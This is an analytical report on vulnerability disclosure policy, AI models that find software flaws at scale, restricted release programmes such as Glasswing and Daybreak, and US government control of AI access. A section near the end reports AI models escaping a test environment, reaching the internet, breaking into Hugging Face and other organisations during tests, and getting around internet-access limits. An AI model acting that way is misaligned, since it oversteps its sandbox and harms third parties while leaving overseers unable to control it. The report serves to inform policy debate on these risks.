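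Neither study measured how often a rival state finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret, which is what an agency most needs to know. Ablon and Bogart accept that the overlap between two secret collections could be higher than their figure, because both sides want similar flaws, or lower, because a team with a few good exploits for one target tends to stop looking for more. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, the slides from a panel that summer by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, describes public research on zero-days as sparse.

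RAND also found that no feature of a flaw, such as its type or the system it affected, reliably predicted a long life, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference. The equities board is supposed to judge how likely others are to find a flaw, and this finding suggests that it has little evidence to use. BUSBY had also bought nine exploits from outsiders, and seven of them died after an average of less than a year and a half. The sample is tiny, but bought flaws are also the ones an agency can exclude from review by signing a non-disclosure agreement. A seller has most reason to ask for such an agreement if it plans to sell the same flaw to someone else.

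### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for the part of Windows that shares files between computers. Windows miscalculated the size of a list in certain messages, set aside too little memory for it and wrote past the end of that memory. An attacker could use this flaw to run any program on a vulnerable computer, without a password or a mistake by its user. That program could then attack other computers in the same way.

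Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg reported in The Washington Post in May 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. Former officials told them that it produced extraordinary intelligence and that staff had debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret. If that is right, the NSA first decided to keep the flaw during a period when it reviewed flaws on its own, by Daniel's account. The agencies that might have argued for disclosure probably had no say.

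The Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA files in August 2016. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that scrambled files and demanded payment to restore them. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea.

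Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services, and infected hundreds of family doctors' practices. The auditors estimated that the NHS cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, and in five areas emergency patients had to travel further. In 2018 the health department put the cost at £92 million, with about £20 million in lost care and £72 million in computer work afterwards. In a 2019 study, Ghafur and colleagues used hospital records to value the lost hospital activity at £5.9 million, and found no rise in deaths. Their figure is better evidence for the cost of lost care, because the department relied on a rough assumption about how much care stopped, but it leaves out the computer work.

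These are the costs to one health service. In June 2017, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, which also spread using stolen passwords. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

The NSA's secrecy was only partly to blame for this. Microsoft had released the patch 59 days before WannaCry struck, and every infected NHS organisation was running either unpatched Windows or a version that Microsoft no longer supported. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw in 2012, some computers would still have been unpatched, but far fewer, because their owners would have had five years to install the patch instead of two months. Attackers would also have had to write their own exploit instead of using the leaked one, which professionals had spent years making reliable.

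The NSA may have lost control of related tools even before the leak. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group that other researchers link to China, had been using versions of the leaked tools since March 2016. The Microsoft update that fixed EternalBlue's flaw also fixed one of the flaws these tools exploited. Symantec thought the group had probably rebuilt the tools after watching them used in an attack. Ablon and Bogart's interviewees didn't believe they had ever lost an exploit because a customer used it, but they couldn't see what their customers did.

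At *h* = 0.057, the formula gives a 25 per cent chance that others would find a flaw within five years. That risk might have looked acceptable for such a useful exploit. In this case the worst damage came through theft, which no study of rediscovery would have predicted.

### What AI does to the value of a kept flaw

Suppose several teams independently search the same program, and each has a 1 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw in a year. With six teams, the chance that at least one finds it is about 6 per cent, close to RAND's yearly median. With 70 teams, it is about 50 per cent. If anyone can rent a capable model, there could easily be that many teams, because each would no longer need its own experts.

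But teams that use the same model aren't independent. If the model can't recognise a flaw, all 70 teams may miss it, and if it can, most of them may find it within weeks. An average rate obscures the difference between secret flaws that today's models can find and those they can't. Each new model can find some flaws that earlier models couldn't, so the risk would jump with each release. At the pace AISI has measured, a board that reconsiders each flaw once a year could easily act too late.

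The public evidence that AI has already raised *h* is indirect. Many organisations now search software with strong models, but Irregular's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol showed that two such models don't always find the same flaws. Published totals of AI discoveries don't show how many flaws were found more than once. Software makers could measure this duplication by recording how often users of different models report the same flaw.

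Kovacs (2026) reports Google's finding that flaws discovered by AI are more likely than others to allow remote code execution, which means running a program on someone else's computer from a distance. EternalBlue did this, and agencies value such flaws highly. The finding may partly reflect what people ask their models to look for, but it suggests that AI is searching for the same kinds of flaws as agencies.

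AI also makes a secret flaw easier to replace. Ablon and Bogart describe two reasons why rediscovery might be rare. If a program has many flaws, fixing one protects people only a little, because attackers can use another. If flaws are few and hard to find, fixing one helps more, but other people are less likely to find it. Recent AI searches of open-source software have found many flaws, which favours the first explanation for much of that software. An agency that holds a flaw in such software can disclose it and use its own model to search for another when it needs one. The agency gives up more by disclosing if the target is well defended or the operation has a fixed date, because the search might fail.

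### When disclosure is the risky choice

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so disclosure starts a race between them and the people who install the patch. The government cannot fully control who learns of a flaw early. The software's maker may warn its partners and customers, for instance, and Chinese law requires companies to report new flaws to the state within two days.

Suppose a flaw affects 10,000 computers and, in the worst case, attackers have a working exploit on the day the patch appears. If half of the remaining owners install the patch each month, 10,000 computers are exposed in the first month, 5,000 in the second, 2,500 in the third and so on, for a total of 20,000 computer-months. If an agency instead keeps the flaw secret for a year, others find it during that year with probability *h*. If they do, they find it on average halfway through, which leaves all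 10,000 computers exposed for six months, or 60,000 computer-months. The expected exposure is therefore 3,420 computer-months at *h* = 0.057 and 30,000 at *h* = 0.5.

Secrecy is the better choice in this example as long as *h* is below about a third. If half of the remaining owners patched each week instead of each month, the limit would fall to about 8 per cent. Faster patching therefore strengthens the case for disclosure.

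The example overstates the benefit of secrecy in two ways. First, attackers have in the past exploited only a small share of discovered flaws, so disclosure was much safer than in the example, though AI may bring this worst case closer. Second, keeping the flaw secret usually only delays the race, and the computers face the same 20,000 computer-months when the patch comes. The exception is when the maker happens to rewrite that part of the program, which removes the flaw without a race. Exploit writers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits ended this way.

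How many flaws software makers can fix also matters. Shivam, in *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck*, reports that serious flaws took about two weeks to patch on average, and that maintainers had fixed only 97 of more than 23,000 suspected flaws by May 2026. If an agency sent Ben 300 reports in one afternoon, he couldn't tell which flaw to fix first, and an attacker could steal any of the reports.

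Careful disclosure can reduce these risks. The agency can check its findings, send the worst ones first and include a tested patch. The maker can release a patch and hold back the explanation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website, and the patch came out while the technical details stayed private. An attacker can still compare the old code with the new, but has to work out what the change was for.

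### Flaws that an agency finds with a company's model

*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the coming surge in AI-discovered flaws requires changes to the equities process. It also notes that NSA hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to disclose them, so secrecy doesn't always serve the agency's interests.

The process depends on people reviewing flaws one at a time. It led to 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023, whereas an agency with a strong model might find 1,000 flaws in a month. The government could disclose most of them automatically, and the board could review only those that an agency asks to keep secret. The government would also need to decide when an AI finding counts as a vulnerability. The charter covers flaws that the government knows about, but much of what an AI agent finds is only a candidate until somebody tests it. An agency could hold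 thousands of untested candidates, test a few whenever it needed a flaw, and have nothing to submit until it had tested them.

The US government's charter has no special rule for flaws that an agency finds with a company's model, and no later public rule appears to add one. The general rule should therefore apply. If NSA staff use Mythos to find a new flaw in ShedBook, the flaw should go before the board because the government now knows about it. But the exception for non-disclosure agreements might let an agency avoid that review. The exception dates from a time when agencies bought single flaws from sellers, and a confidentiality clause in an AI contract could be much broader. A contract could close this gap by stating that its secrecy terms never cover flaws in other people's software.

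The AI model's developer may not learn of the flaw either. When a model runs on a classified network, its records stay there. OpenAI's disclosure policy covers flaws that the company's own systems find, but disclosure of flaws that customers find depends largely on the customers and their contracts. If Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA, as the Financial Times reported, they might see such a flaw, but they couldn't lawfully tell the software's maker while the flaw remained classified.

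## How companies limit access to their strongest cyber models

AI companies can withhold models that find software flaws by the thousand, a broader form of secrecy than an intelligence agency keeping a single flaw to itself. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had equally capable tools. OpenAI sells its strongest models more widely but limits who may use their full hacking skills. Both policies give defenders a head start, probably of months, but defenders have so far found flaws much faster than anyone has repaired them.

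### The steps of a restricted release

A company first tests a new model's hacking skills, often with help from outsiders such as AISI, and may delay the release if the results are worrying. OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 after safety tests showed what it classes as critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

The company then has to decide whether safeguards would make a public release safe enough. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or use a second program to block them. Neither works well for hacking, because Ben and a vandal may make the same request, and a model that refuses both stops Ben from checking his own program. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says the company withheld Mythos Preview because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong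 enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

The company then chooses who gets access anyway. Anthropic began with 12 technology and security firms and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a summary of Anthropic's announcement. The White House opposed wider access, which limited Anthropic's choice. OpenAI takes applications instead. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*, and later made it part of Daybreak, its collection of security tools and programmes.

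Daybreak has had two levels of access since August. Under the rules OpenAI published in late November, any adult can apply for Daybreak Blue, which makes some models refuse fewer requests about reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking patches. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which adds security testing and vulnerability research. GPT-6 Astra generally keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users and relaxes them for Red users. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, requires separate approval on top of Red.

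Approved users must also agree to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and not to resell their access or build it into a product for customers. The reduced refusals stay off until an administrator turns them on. For GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation must also connect from approved internet addresses. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI trained the previous specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse to look for vulnerabilities in systems in everyday use.

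Such controls can fail if even one partner is careless. The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model raises AI security concerns*, citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's outside suppliers on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. It says the group didn't use the model for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of a breach of its own systems.

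The last step is a wider release with safeguards, which the two companies have handled differently. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, about four weeks after announcing the delay. Two days earlier, it had named Astra the first model to reach OpenAI's critical level for hacking. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, in June. Since August, it has let customers use Mythos 5 to scan their code, but they receive only the results and can't instruct the model themselves, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

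| | Anthropic's Project Glasswing | OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| What the company limits | The whole model | The hacking skills of models it sells widely, plus a few specialised models |
| Who gets in | About 200 organisations by June 2026 | Individuals and organisations for Blue, organisations only for Red |
| How they get in | By invitation | By application and review |
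| Credits for using the models | Up to $100 million | $10 million |

The OpenAI figure comes from Developments Today's *A cyber defense program built around controlled access* and predates the August expansion. Anthropic's approach protects the public better if safeguards fail, because most people can't reach the model. OpenAI's approach lets many more defenders use a strong model, but the public is safe only as long as nobody finds a way around the refusals.

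### What Glasswing found and what others confirmed

Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in the first month. Cloudflare counted 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't check most of these counts. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to flaws Anthropic itself discovers, so it doesn't require partners to publish what they find in their own code.

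The search of open-source software is easier to follow, because Anthropic publishes running totals.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009 (94.2 per cent) as real. Anthropic gives priority to candidates that look most serious. Its figure for confirmed flaws includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so it is a better measure of the model's accuracy than of how many useful reports maintainers receive.

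The models tend to overrate the danger of the flaws they find. In May the firms agreed with only 62 per cent of the high and critical ratings they checked. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for published flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had scored. Claude put 91.5 per cent of them in the top two classes, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities.

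Maintainers can also reject a finding altogether. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. By November he had published 34 reports from Anthropic, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and still had nine to assess. That means he had confirmed 24 per cent of the 25 he had assessed. One project can't represent all 680, and a maintainer may reject a real bug because it poses no security risk. But the result suggests that the firms' 94 per cent is a poor guide to what a maintainer will find worth fixing.

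VulnCheck also disputes the number of repairs. Anthropic reported 629, but VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the company's public ledger of individual findings. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because the ledger gives a flaw's details only after its disclosure period ends. Between September and November, Anthropic's total rose from 421 to 629, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. The ledger's count almost certainly leaves out real repairs, since VulnCheck itself had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws (CVEs) to Anthropic's work.

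Attackers had used only two of those 442 flaws, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. At the historical rate of 5 to 6 per cent, they would have used 22 to 27. But these flaws are new, and attackers have had little time to use them. A successful programme would also produce a low number, because its purpose is to repair flaws before anyone exploits them. The count therefore doesn't show how many flaws were harmless and how many were dangerous but fixed in time.

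### Why repair is slower than discovery

People still have to check the findings and write the patches, and the maintainers who do much of this work are often volunteers. Some of them asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic said it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Anthropic then introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort the results themselves. This shortens Anthropic's queue but gives maintainers more of the work.

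Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 more of the reported flaws, or about three a day, while the models produced 28 new candidates for every patch. At that rate of patching, it would take almost four years to fix the other 4,458 flaws Anthropic had already reported. The wait should be shorter, because Anthropic doesn't hear of every repair and some of the reports will turn out to be wrong. But waiting is risky, because other people were already finding some of the same flaws. Garrity found 18 that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

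Organisations that own their code can patch it much faster. Anthropic says business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They had staff to do the work and didn't need anyone else's agreement.

Most of the funding in Glasswing was for using the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. Notebookcheck reports that $2.5 million of the donations went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security programmes, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which planned to spend it on build systems, security processes and support for its projects. Partners can use the credits to find flaws and write patches, but credits don't pay volunteers for the slower work of reading flaw reports. In August Anthropic committed another $35 million in credits to open-source security.

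### The case for differential access

Differential access means giving defenders more access than everyone else. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), an AISI-supported study published ten months before Glasswing began, makes the fullest argument for it. The study argues that withholding a strong model from everyone doesn't stop attackers from getting similar abilities, because they may steal the model, build their own or use an open-weight one. Defenders would then face attacks they had never been able to practise against, which the study calls an "offensive overhang".

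It gives developers three options:

| Option | When it fits | Who gets the abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | The risk is low | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders |
| Manage Access | The risk is medium or fairly high | Vetted users, in tiers |
| Deny by Default | The model could give a small group the powers of a state | A few chosen defenders, or only the developer and governments |

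To choose between them, a developer rates the model from 0, no skill, to 6, the skill of a well-resourced state. The rating is the model's highest score on any kind of task. The developer also sets a goal, such as fewer flaws in open-source code. Finally, it judges each defender's maturity (how well and safely the defender could use the model) and criticality (how much damage would follow if an attacker got in). Apple is high on both. A water company may be critical but have no one who can run the model. Ben would score low on both, so under the study's approach he would benefit indirectly, from repairs to the software that ShedBook is built on.

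The companies' programmes resemble schemes described in the study. One would give a small group of major software and security firms early use of a model, much as Glasswing does. Another would let vetted researchers make requests that the model refuses from others, as Daybreak does. For the most dangerous models, the study proposes that the developer run the tests and share only the results. Anthropic now does something similar with Mythos 5.

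Just Security argues that the approach suits hacking better than other dangerous abilities, because finding flaws helps defenders fix them almost as readily as it helps attackers exploit them. But *Asymmetry by Design* also lists reasons for doubt. Vetting is slow and complicated. Tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor organisations and may break competition law. Chosen defenders become attractive targets, and the break-in on Glasswing's first day supports this concern. The study also acknowledges that nobody yet knows which AI-enabled attacks matter most, and that ordinary measures such as a second login step may sometimes help more than any model.

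### How long the head start lasts

The head start ends when attackers can use a similar model without restrictions. Anthropic has suggested that this could take 6 to 24 months. A more direct measure is the open-weight lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a score first reached by the best closed model. AISI has put this lag at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. IAPS cites a similar estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones.

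Counted from 7 April 2026, AISI's range of 4 to 7 months ended between August and early November. Anthropic's runs from October 2026 to April 2028. AISI's figures deserve more weight because they come from tests of earlier models, whereas Anthropic's range is a forecast and too wide to plan with. Attacks won't necessarily begin when open-weight models match the test scores, because attackers also need time, computing power and good agent software. They may not need an equal model either. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, an open-weight model that is 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks roughly a third to a half as long, which is enough for many attacks.

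Commercial rivals caught up faster. In April, the Council on Foreign Relations cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic. But by May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's cyber range The Last Ones. So although Anthropic could delay public access to its own model, how soon the public got a similar one also depended on OpenAI's safeguards.

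Whether patches reach users in time depends mostly on how long a flaw waits for review. Suppose Mythos Preview found the missing check in ShedBook on the first day of Glasswing. Once Ben receives the report, he takes two weeks to release a patch, the average Anthropic gave for serious flaws. Each month after that, half of the libraries still without the patch install it. The table shows the share of libraries still exposed when attackers get a similar model.

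| Wait before Ben gets the report | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 17% | 2% | Almost none |
| 6 months | All | 69% | Almost none |

Even a short head start mostly protects against a flaw near the front of the review queue, but there is little protection against one that waits six months. Most of the 37,966 candidate flaws were still waiting for review in November, seven months after the programme began.

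The example is favourable to defenders. Anthropic's two-week average came from the programme's first months, so it may leave out the flaws that take longest to fix. The credit-rating company Moody's found that flaws attackers already use typically take three months to patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Some computers never get the patch. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* notes Anthropic's view that securing critical infrastructure could take years, and predicts that well-resourced defenders will have only a temporary advantage.

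A head start of 4 to 7 months is therefore long enough to repair the worst flaws in browsers, cloud services and other software whose owners can update it themselves, but not to clear the whole backlog or fix flaws in equipment that people rarely update.

### Objections to restricted release

Critics suspect that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview partly for publicity. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and rejected the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic kept the details private.

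Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, replies that a company in fierce competition would be unlikely to spend more than $1 billion on a model and then refuse to sell it just for attention. That is a good argument against pure hype, but Anthropic didn't give up all the income from the model. Once their credits run out, participants pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company may also have gained customers for its other products.

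The evidence on Mythos Preview's capabilities is mixed. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found the model around seven months ahead of the trend, but most of those tests measure how well a model builds exploits. Schneier's doubt is about finding flaws, where the evidence supports him more. Anthropic itself says that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, although not the most sophisticated ones. If so, restricting Mythos Preview did more to keep attackers from getting exploits than from learning about flaws.

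Others object that a private company is deciding which firms gain an advantage, since a security firm with early access can improve its products before its competitors can. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Glasswing included Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI, and Just Security raises the concern that Glasswing concentrates responsibility in a few large companies. Anthropic answers that it started with software that billions of people depend on, so repairs to it protect many people who never use the model. It has also released some of the tools its partners used, so that others can use them with its public models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) promises to equip trusted defenders "everywhere", and open applications do reach more defenders than invitations. In both cases, however, the company still decides who gets access, and many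 of the organisations that attackers hit most often were not among the first chosen.

Nobody outside the companies can check whether they grant access fairly. OpenAI says it considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", but it doesn't say how it weighs these factors or publish how many people it turns down. The US equities board also lists its factors without weights, so the companies are no worse than the government in this respect. *Asymmetry by Design* urges developers to be open about how they grant access, but neither company has disclosed very much.

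Anthropic has done more to let people check its findings. For each flaw that it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, or fingerprint, of the full description. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed the text. The hash doesn't prove that a flaw is real, which the maintainer still has to judge, and Anthropic's hashes don't cover the thousands of flaws that partners found in their own software.

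### Break-ins by the companies' own agents

Restricting access to trusted users doesn't stop a model from attacking someone on its own during a test. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it disclosed that the model had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and posted details of what it had done. More serious cases followed in the summer.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It published that report on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. The research organisations METR and Redwood released their own reviews the same day, so readers didn't have to rely on OpenAI's account alone.

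On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April, so the earliest case took at least three months to become public. Reuters reported a fourth case in September. OpenAI took no more than five days to report that an agent in training had got around limits on its internet access on 20 September.

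Both companies were slow at first, and they decided themselves how much to reveal. But they published the names of the models involved, rough dates and some account of what went wrong. OpenAI also let outsiders examine its largest case. Other developers could use that information to look for the same mistake in their own tests.

An agency running a classified programme would have to tell the public much less. US intelligence agencies must keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of significant failures, but those reports are normally secret. The equities process wouldn't apply, because it covers flaws rather than intrusions. If an AI agent run by the NSA strayed from a test into a hospital's network, no published rule appears to require the agency to tell the public, and it could classify the details. The hospital might notice the break-in and announce it, as Hugging Face did,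 but it might never learn whose agent was responsible.

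## How the US government controls access to company models

The US government has a large say in who may use the strongest AI models, though it doesn't build them. In 2026 it shut Anthropic out of Pentagon work, asked developers to hand over new models early, objected to some of the developers' chosen partners, and applied an export rule, which led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Officials often exercised this control without a published rule, so outsiders can't always tell a request from an order.

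### Buying models on the government's terms

The mildest way for the government to control a model is to set terms when it buys it. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. Under that language, a supplier can't prohibit the Pentagon from using its model in any way the law allows.

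NSPM-11, the 5 June memorandum that told agencies to adopt commercial models quickly, goes further. It requires national security agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An army has good reason not to buy equipment that its maker can switch off remotely.

A model's developer could interfere with the army's use of it in several ways. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can cut off access in minutes. If the army has its own copy, the developer can still send an update that changes how the model behaves. The developer can also train the model before delivery to refuse certain tasks, and every copy will then refuse them. Contract terms and an installed copy can deal with cut-offs and surprise updates. Trained refusals are harder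 to classify as interference, because a refusal the developer announced in advance stops the army from using the model for that task but is also part of the product the army agreed to buy.

The memorandum also forbids the agencies to use AI to censor speech or conduct unlawful surveillance, and it holds commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The government is in effect offering these rules as reassurance to suppliers who worry about "any lawful use", but they will satisfy only suppliers who trust the law to forbid whatever they object to.

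As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against these policies, even if the company is a subcontractor. Given the word "repeatedly", one refusal probably isn't enough. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year, for instance to test a model or share threat intelligence, but must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was more than three months old when the memorandum was issued, but the memorandum doesn't name the company.

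### Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic refused on 26 February because it wouldn't drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

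The next day President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth signed the formal finding on 3 March. On 6 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Contractors also had to stop using them in Pentagon work.

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

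| | Section 3252 of the US law on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage or subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
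| Result | Court set the designation aside | Court upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the narrower law didn't cover a supplier that enforces its contract in good faith. She also concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In her view, they had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model.

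In the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the broader law, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating the product's design and operation. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but they held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised.

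Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing by the full court, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company contends that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

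Every software maker decides what its product won't do. Suppose Ben built ShedBook to reject bookings longer than two weeks and refused when the army base asked for longer ones. His refusal could fit the majority's definition, although a court might well find that a limit on lorry bookings poses no serious risk to national security.

The Pentagon has a good reason to avoid a tool that may refuse an order in the middle of an operation. That reason would justify buying from someone else, but it is less clear whether it justifies stopping contractors from using Claude in their own Pentagon work, much of which has nothing to do with weapons or surveillance. The law allows an exclusion only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and Hegseth found that none was.

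The timing also weakens the Pentagon's case. In a brief of 20 October, 17 former national security officials pointed out that Hegseth announced the decision four days before the formal finding, which they called "conclusion first and justification later" (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The officials came from administrations of both parties, though the best-known served Democratic presidents. They also noted that the Pentagon was still interested in Mythos. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly had it within weeks of the ban. The two positions can be reconciled, because losing access to a model could do much more harm to a unit relying on it in combat than to a red team, which would lose some test results.

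As of late November, the September ruling was the latest in the case. A Trump-aligned think tank has backed the Pentagon (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government asked the full court to refuse a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling doesn't stop other departments from buying it.

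### What the executive order of 2 June asks of developers

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order about unreleased AI models. An early draft would have made government review compulsory, and a later one asked for 90 days of early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump cancelled a first signing because he didn't want to slow innovation.

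The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer that takes part would go through these steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing is a "covered frontier model".
2. The government assesses the model's hacking skills with a classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides whether it passes the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian agency for cyber defence.
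3. If the model passes, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government select those partners together.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, although news reports often describe them as a delay before public release. A model could go to the government on 1 November, to chosen companies on 1 December and to the public the following spring, and the order sets no limit on the wait between the last two. The cut from 90 days to 30 still matters because, at the pace AISI measured early in 2026, the length of hacking task that the best models can handle grows by about 16 per cent in 30 days and 55 per cent in 90.

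The order doesn't specify what the government may do with the model during that time. It mentions "use" requirements but leaves them to the framework. Early access mainly protects the public if the NSA may only test the model. But if the NSA may also use the model to search foreign software for flaws, the agency gets a head start of up to a month on the companies that would fix them.

The Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, helps design the benchmark, but the order doesn't list it among those consulted on whether a model is covered. The general who runs Cyber Command makes that decision.

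Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. This limit applies only to that section, so the government keeps any power it has under other laws, including export law. The order also gives nobody a right they could enforce in court, so a company that officials reject as a partner can't sue under it.

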